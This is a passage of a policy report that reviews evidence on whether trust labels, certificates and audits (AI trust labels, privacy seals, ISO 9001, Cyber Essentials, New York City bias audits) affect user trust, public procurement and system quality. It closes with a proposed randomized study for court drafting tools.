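The name of a label may have a small effect of its own. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word used made no significant difference to how people judged three specific scenarios, including whether they blamed the AI. But those who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. This is weak evidence, because these were two significant results among many comparisons and the study had no group without a label. Still, a court has no reason to suggest that its drafting software is benevolent, so "tested for citation errors" would be a safer name than "trustworthy AI".

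### Newer experiments

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger guarantee than an ordinary certificate. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input, which testing a sample of inputs cannot establish. For an automated investment adviser, the property might be that a client who wants to avoid risk never gets a risky portfolio.

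The researchers asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no quality assurance. A second got an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German inspection company best known for checking cars. A third got an AI adviser that had been formally verified, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
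|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI advisers. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median investment for the verified adviser and suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people noticing. But people tended to choose round numbers, so a few different choices can shift the median a lot, and a rank-based test found no significant difference either. The averages are compatible with people investing anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more when advised by the verified adviser than by the one without assurance. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate effect on investment, but it provides little evidence of one.

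Participants then learned how the investment had done after five years. Those told of a 10% annual gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, and those told of a 3% annual loss rated it at 3.4. Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem, because markets affect returns and a proof is better evidence about the software. However, participants were also told that the investment strategy had succeeded or failed, so changing their minds was partly reasonable. Litigants have even less to go on, because they usually see only one result. About half of them lose, so a certificate on the court's website may affect their trust much less than the judgment does.

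*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where a fictional AI decides whom to interview. In the first experiment, a simple label raised people's belief in the AI's competence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points. In the second, the same label for the same AI had about twice the effect (2.1 and 2.2 points). Both samples were recruited through social media and direct messages, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

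In the second experiment, a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust by about half a point more than the simple label, even though it gave no test results. A supplier could exploit this by printing a list of principles on its product at almost no cost.

The two teams described their labels differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the label meant the AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Tausch and colleagues told them that the TÜV certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. If this made the difference, a certificate reassures people much less when its limits are stated honestly. That would be good for a court, since people who know that a certificate covers only procedures have no reason to trust the drafts more.

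None of these experiments varied whether the AI deserved its label, so they cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. The Dublin study of explanations had the same limitation. A better experiment would label some good tools and some bad ones, then test whether the labels helped people tell them apart.

In De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, with a representative British sample, people who had seen a labelled AI had less trust in an unlabelled one. This gives suppliers a reason to apply for a label once their competitors have one. It could also be unfair to tools that no scheme covers. If a court displayed a label for its drafting tool, litigants might doubt its unlabelled transcription software, even if that software was good.

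### From trust to reliance

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of an academic experiment, describes one of the few tests in which people used the AI after seeing the certificate. The 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the AI, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 versus 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 versus 3.87). After they used it, reliability mattered most, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate.

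According to OwnYourAI, the certificate also helped users of unreliable systems to follow correct advice more often. A judge must also reject wrong advice, and the summary mentions no improvement in that. The results also depend on people finding out how reliable the system is. A judge whose drafting tool invents a provision in 2% of orders might use it for weeks before noticing, and would be less vigilant until then.

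*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that tested warnings instead of endorsements. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot they had instructed to be sycophantic, treating the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

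The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see AI and how it influences them. The fullest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect was significant, but the two are almost the same size, so they are weak evidence of a gap. The result for making amends is clearer, since the warning's effect on it was close to zero. It is safer to conclude that warnings have small effects on people's opinions of AI and, at best, small effects on its influence.

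This gives courts a reason not to count a warning as a safeguard until someone has tested it. A banner such as "this tool may omit arguments" could persuade judges that the tool is imperfect without helping them notice the argument missing from a draft. An assessor could check this by running the planted-error test with and without the banner.

### Why these participants tell us little about court buyers

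The people in these experiments looked at a label for a few minutes and had nothing to lose. An official who buys software for a ministry may spend months on the decision, and can read the test report behind the certificate and question the supplier. The official may also have to justify the choice years later.

Not all of these differences make officials harder to influence. A certificate is a useful defence if a purchase goes wrong, so an official might prefer a certified tool without believing that it is better. An official with two weeks to assess twelve bids might also welcome a shortcut. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners, mostly software and AI specialists, a label modelled on the EU's energy labels. One software developer praised it for helping him reach a decision immediately. A quick decision is convenient when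 choosing between two image classifiers for a prototype, but a ministry that chose a drafting tool this way would skip the careful evaluation that the choice requires.

Knowing about AI seems to make people more demanding about the process behind a label. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay people. The experts' trust depended on how robust the certification process was, and they wanted a new check after each update. The lay people saw certification more positively and preferred an annual check. In Fischer and colleagues' interviews, trust depended mostly on whether the label was easy to use and its issuer credible. Interviewees disagreed on whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves.

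These interviews covered too few people to show how common any view is, and few of the participants buy software for public bodies. Tausch and colleagues call for studies of professional buyers. Perhaps the closest experiment to a real purchase is *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which used a simulated market for AI products and found that even partial disclosure of quality can improve people's choices. This supports publishing error rates, but it is not evidence about a mark that reads only "certified".

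No study seems to have measured whether a label changes what courts buy. A ministry could test this by asking its procurement staff to each score ten invented bids for a drafting tool. Every bid would include a test report, half showing a low error rate and half a high one, and the researchers would attach a certificate to bids at random. If the certificate raised the scores of good and bad tools equally, officials would be rewarding the certificate itself. The researchers should also record how often officials open the test report, because officials could make worse decisions if a certificate leads them to skip it.

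### France's certificate for online dispute resolution

A French law of 23 March 2019 allows online conciliation, mediation and arbitration services to seek voluntary certification from an accredited body. These services help people settle disputes, such as those over unpaid invoices, without a judge.

The main legal duties apply whether or not a service is certified. A service must protect personal data and confidentiality, and it may not rely solely on an algorithm or other automated processing of personal data. If it uses such processing at all, it must say so and get the parties' express consent.

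Suppliers have little reason to apply for a certificate. They have to prepare and pay for an assessment to get a mark showing that they do what the law mostly requires anyway. The certificate does not entitle them to cases from the courts, and an uncertified competitor can offer the same service. Users would also have to learn what the mark means before it could attract them. A supplier might still want it to reassure large customers such as insurers, but those customers can inspect the service themselves.

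The number of certified services is a poor measure of the scheme's success, because the law automatically certifies some people, including court conciliators and officially listed consumer mediators. Their certification does not show that they thought the mark was worth applying for. A fair evaluation would exclude them, count the other services that applied, and ask those that did not apply why, because cost, ignorance of the scheme and fear of failing would each call for a different remedy.

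The French suppliers' code on generative AI involves no outside check and has about eighteen signatories, while neither publisher in Hyde and colleagues' trial got as far as an evaluation. Uptake is probably easiest for the labels that prove least, so a ministry should not judge a scheme by its number of members.

### Cyber Essentials, a certificate that buyers require

The UK government requires a Cyber Essentials certificate for some of its contracts. The scheme covers five basic protections against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, user access control, malware protection, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

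Since October 2014, central government has required the certificate, or equivalent protections, for certain contracts, such as those that involve handling citizens' personal data. A supplier that cannot meet this condition doesn't get the work, so the requirement affects purchasing regardless of anyone's trust.

Tens of thousands of organisations now get a certificate each year, far more than have obtained any AI label. They are still a small share of the UK's more than five million businesses, though most of those have no employees. Requiring a certificate for some public contracts evidently does not make it normal among other businesses. Court software might be different because it has so few buyers.

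The UK government often cites insurance data according to which organisations with the Cyber Essentials protections make 92% fewer claims. This does not show that certification prevents 92% of incidents, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Take an invented example in which the certificate has no effect at all:

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | All firms | Claims | Claim rate |
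|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 | 100 | 900 | 26 | 2.9% |
| Not certified | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 94 | 8.5% |

Suppose 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, with or without a certificate. Certified firms could still make 66% fewer claims because most of them were already careful. The real reduction is larger, and prompt updates and firewalls plausibly prevent some attacks. But nobody can tell from the insurance figure alone how much of the difference the scheme caused.

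If certified firms have fewer incidents, a certificate helps a ministry choose a safer supplier, whether or not certification caused the difference. The cause matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to require certification, because careless firms that fill in a questionnaire under pressure may remain careless.

A lottery could help distinguish between the two explanations. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre offered small charities and legal aid firms free help with certification. If such a programme has more applicants than places, its organisers could allocate the places at random, then compare incidents among applicants who got a place with incidents among those who did not. A judiciary could do the same with free assessments for small suppliers of court software.

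### Using a label in a court tender

A ministry that wants certified tools can require the certificate, give extra points for it, or use it only as evidence for particular claims. A strict requirement is the most powerful option but also the riskiest. If three companies sell drafting tools in the country's language and only one is certified, the requirement leaves one bidder, which faces no competition on price. Extra points keep the others in the competition, but a supplier with a certificate for its management procedures could beat an uncertified one whose drafts contain fewer errors.

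EU procurement law limits these choices. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, a buyer may demand a specific label only if:

- its criteria concern the product or service in question, and anyone can verify them objectively
- interested groups could take part in an open process for setting them
- any company can apply, and the applicants do not control the body that sets the criteria

The buyer must also accept equivalent labels. If a supplier could not get the label in time through no fault of its own, it may prove in another way that it meets the criteria.

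Under these rules, a ministry could not simply require bidders to sign a code that suppliers wrote for themselves. A label that judges and outside experts designed for drafting tools would have a much better chance of qualifying. Because officials must accept equivalents, they also have to state in the tender what the label proves. Otherwise they cannot decide whether a rival's test report proves the same thing.

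The planned English code may at some point become a condition of purchase too. Whoever drafts it would then face the same problem as any buyer, because an official cannot verify "uses AI responsibly" in a bid. A condition such as "no more than 1% of drafts cite a provision that does not exist, as shown by an independent test on at least 500 of this court's files" is much easier to apply. A supplier could meet it with a certificate or a single test report, and the ministry could put the same figure in the contract and claim its money back if the tool later falls short.

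## Whether labels change how the labelled systems behave

Suppliers have a reason to get a label if a ministry includes it in its tender criteria, but getting the label does not necessarily make their tools more accurate, fairer or more secure.

### The argument for voluntary labels

The usual argument relies on what economists call signalling. When buyers cannot see quality, good suppliers do something visible that bad ones would find too expensive to copy. According to Adra-e, the fourteen EU member states that favoured self-certification hoped for a similar effect, thinking it would give AI developers an incentive to promote trustworthy AI. The argument has four steps, and each needs its own test.

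| Step | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Sound providers can meet the criteria more cheaply than unsound ones | What each applicant spent on repairs, tests and fees, compared with its error rate before it applied |
| Assessors can tell the two apart | The share of tools with planted faults that assessors pass |
| Buyers reward the label | Prices and contracts for similar tools with and without it |
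| Providers therefore improve their tools | Error rates before and after, for labelled tools and comparable unlabelled ones |

The last step does not follow from the other three. Suppose a label is worth €100,000 in extra profit. A supplier with a sound drafting tool would spend €30,000 on tests and paperwork to get it. A supplier with an unsound tool would spend €150,000, because it would have to repair the tool first. Only the first supplier applies, so the ministry learns which tool to buy, but neither tool has changed.

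If the label were worth €200,000, the second supplier would have a reason to make the repairs. But if the supplier could pass by spending €50,000 to fit its tool to the published test cases, it would do that instead. A bigger reward therefore encourages both real improvement and cheating, and the quality of the assessment determines which is cheaper.

Self-certification does badly on the first two steps because filling in a form is about as easy for an unsound supplier as for a sound one, and nobody checks the answers.

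### When worse providers apply more often

A label can leave buyers worse off than no label if it attracts unsound providers more strongly than sound ones, a problem called adverse selection. In a hypothetical group of 100 providers, 30 are unsound. If 28 of the sound providers and 24 of the unsound ones get the label, about 46% of labelled providers are unsound, compared with 30% of the whole group.

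| | Sound | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Unlabelled | 42 | 6 | 13% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 30% |

A ministry that picks a provider at random has a 30% chance of getting an unsound one. If it insists on the label, the chance rises to 46%, so it would do best to avoid labelled providers.

This could happen without fraud. Well-known suppliers with satisfied customers may not bother to apply, while suppliers that buyers doubt have more to gain from a certificate. The experiments by Adam and colleagues fit this explanation, since certificates helped only the websites that people would otherwise have trusted less.

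*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to show that a label should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound providers are more likely to have it than unsound ones. For example, if 40% of sound providers and 80% of unsound ones have the label, seeing it should lower the buyer's confidence.

A better assessor could fix this, but would have to be quite good. If the same 52 providers apply and all the sound ones pass, the assessor must reject more than 12 of the 24 unsound ones before a labelled provider is a better choice than one picked at random.

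### Privacy seals on websites

Edelman looked for adverse selection among the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. This is difficult to study because seals are only needed when people can't easily tell which sites are trustworthy. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

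His sample was about half a million of the most popular sites. Of the 924 with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% (50 sites) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained significant when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287 (1.0%). Edelman concludes that it had some positive value, but the evidence for this is weak because three sites are very few. The true share of untrustworthy sites could plausibly have been 2.7%, slightly above that of sites without the seal. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not significantly so. The study does provide good evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign.

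TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards without concluding that any of them required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine had about three dozen privacy rules, and applicants also had to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It was slow, built up a backlog, reported only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. A strict court label could also develop a backlog, certify few systems, and end up closing to new applicants.

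TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes classed good sites as untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its program, and that a database error had put a third on its list. The first objection has some force, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, and Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, did not show that members had broken those rules. He replied in effect that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. Litigants could similarly mistake a court tool's security certificate for a promise of accuracy.

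The study also gives little evidence about whether the seal changed anyone's behaviour. Edelman found that the share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But he classified the early members by how their sites behaved years later, so the increase shows that worse sites joined, not that sites got worse after joining.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought a case against TRUSTe itself. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every member each year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $200,000, and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

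TRUSTe said that it had missed less than 10% of its reviews, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Even if most reviews were done, users could not tell from a seal whether that member's review had been missed. The payment was less than $200 per missed review, while TRUSTe had charged members up to $7,999 a year. A court label would need a larger penalty, or a public list with the date of each tool's last test so that anyone could notice a missed test.

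### ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

Certificates for management procedures have existed for much longer than AI labels, so researchers have had time to follow the companies that got them. ISO 9001 covers how an organisation manages quality, and ISO 14001 covers how it manages its effects on the environment, but neither certifies a product.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. The paper's 2008 version reports that among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and payrolls grew faster.

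As with Cyber Essentials, though, better-run companies may be the ones that apply. Researchers can match companies on measurable traits such as size, but matching them on how well they are run is much harder.

Dick, Casadesus and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2002), in *ISO 9000 Registration's Impact on Sales and Profitability*, compared companies' performance before and after certification and found that success led to certification rather than the other way round. *Shedding Light on Causation between ISO 9000 and Improved Business Performance* (2006) re-examined two American and two European studies that followed companies over time, and concluded that this reverse causation was a major reason why certified companies did better.

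An invented example shows how to separate the effect of certification from differences that existed before it. Suppose certified suppliers of drafting tools get 2% of drafts wrong and uncertified ones get 4.5% wrong, a gap of 2.5 points. A year earlier, before any supplier was certified, the same two groups got 3% and 5% wrong, so two points of the gap already existed. The certified group then improved by half a point more than the other. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, at most that half point can be attributed to certification.

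There is some evidence that ISO 14001 certification changes how facilities behave. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and concluded that certification improved their compliance with environmental regulations. They tried to account for cleaner facilities being more likely to seek certification, but such statistical corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

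Selection probably explains much of the advantage of certified companies, but it may not explain all of it. In any case, a supplier could do well on survival, sales and profits without reducing the number of invented statutes in its drafts.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Edelman (2006) warned that an issuer is unlikely to have strict rules when it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) cites research on pollution which found that companies and their outside auditors had reported false data.

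The most informative of these studies is an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have environmental audits but chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the organisers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

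This is much better evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified companies, because the plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It shows that changing how auditors work can change what the audited companies do. It does not show how much of the effect came from the payment, since the organisers changed several things together. The plants also faced a legal limit and a regulator, whereas a supplier that dislikes an honest assessor can leave a voluntary scheme.

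A court label could copy the cheaper parts of the design. Suppliers would pay into a fund, the scheme would choose the laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat perhaps one test in ten.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required annual bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must examine the tool for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

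The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the published documents as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

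The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Each employer decides whether its own use counts. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Some employers may use no such tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

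One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs. So the law changed at least one company's behaviour, though the company responded by avoiding the tool there rather than making it fairer.

The published results also look selective. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding an audit is rational if a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination and the city is unlikely to notice that the audit is missing.

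For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. Just over half included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some unflattering results were published. But some audits could not have revealed much. One used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of it failing a tool.

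After more than a year of compulsory audits, nobody could tell from the published reports whether hiring tools had become fairer. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Even for those 13, the researchers could not interpret changes in the ratios, because the reports often lacked a version number and some used data from the same period as the year before.

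Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak in the first two years. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The city depended on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

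Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that researchers had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. The review therefore missed the companies most likely to be breaking the law, those that should have published and did not. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.)

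This may be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, with more money and staff and a new data analysis division. It lists automated hiring tools among what companies should check now.

The New York law is a better test of compulsory disclosure than of certification, because it doesn't set a standard that systems must pass. Still, a court scheme could easily repeat its mistakes. The EU AI Act avoids part of the problem by making suppliers register court tools they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. But suppliers of transcription software don't have to register, so they are as hard to detect as New York employers that disclose nothing.

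### Direct evidence on AI systems

There seems to be no direct evidence that a label or certificate has improved an AI system. The experiments by Scharowski, Tausch, De Almeida and their colleagues measured people's reactions, mostly to imaginary systems, which could not have improved. The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed paid more attention to energy use after seeing it on a label, but nobody checked whether they then built more efficient models.

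The closest evidence concerns public criticism rather than labels. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had released new versions, and the error rates for that group had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first test had not covered had error rates of 23% and 31% for that group. Nobody had measured those two before, so they may have been improving as well, but the results suggest that publishing a named company's errors can lead it to fix them.

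A convincing study of whether a label changes how court tools behave needs to assign the label at random among similar tools, then compare those that got it with those that did not. Comparing tools before and after labelling would not be enough, because they can improve for other reasons. Base models improve so quickly that a supplier could cut its errors just by renting a newer one. Developers also fix faults without any label, as the Cour de cassation did with the bias in its anonymisation system.

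There may be only a few suppliers in a country, so it would make sense to draw lots among tasks instead of companies. Suppose ten suppliers each sell a tool that performs four tasks, such as summarising files and drafting cost orders. The study could run as follows:

1. Before the scheme opens, a laboratory tests all forty tasks on files the suppliers have never seen.
2. For each supplier, the organisers draw two tasks that can get the label this year. The other two wait until next year.
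3. After twelve months, the laboratory tests all forty again on new files of the same kind, without telling the people who grade the drafts which tasks had the label.

If the error rate fell from 4% to 2.5% for the labelled tasks and from 4% to 3.5% for the waiting ones, the label's estimated effect would be a reduction of one percentage point. The laboratory would need about 4,600 drafts in each group, or 460 per supplier, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2.5% and 3.5% in the final round. It would need more if errors from the same supplier tend to be similar. Checking that many drafts is affordable if a program can count the errors, as it can with invented provisions, but expensive if a lawyer has to find them.

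The labelled tasks and those waiting for a label would not be fully separate. A repair to the search function might help all four tasks and hide part of the label's effect. A supplier might also move its engineers from the waiting tasks to the labelled ones, which would exaggerate the effect. The organisers could check for this by testing a few tools from suppliers outside the study.

They should also send every supplier the full list of its errors, for both labelled and waiting tasks. Otherwise they could not tell whether a tool improved because its supplier wanted the label or because the supplier had learned what was wrong. If labelled and waiting tasks improved equally, courts could send out the lists and do without the label.
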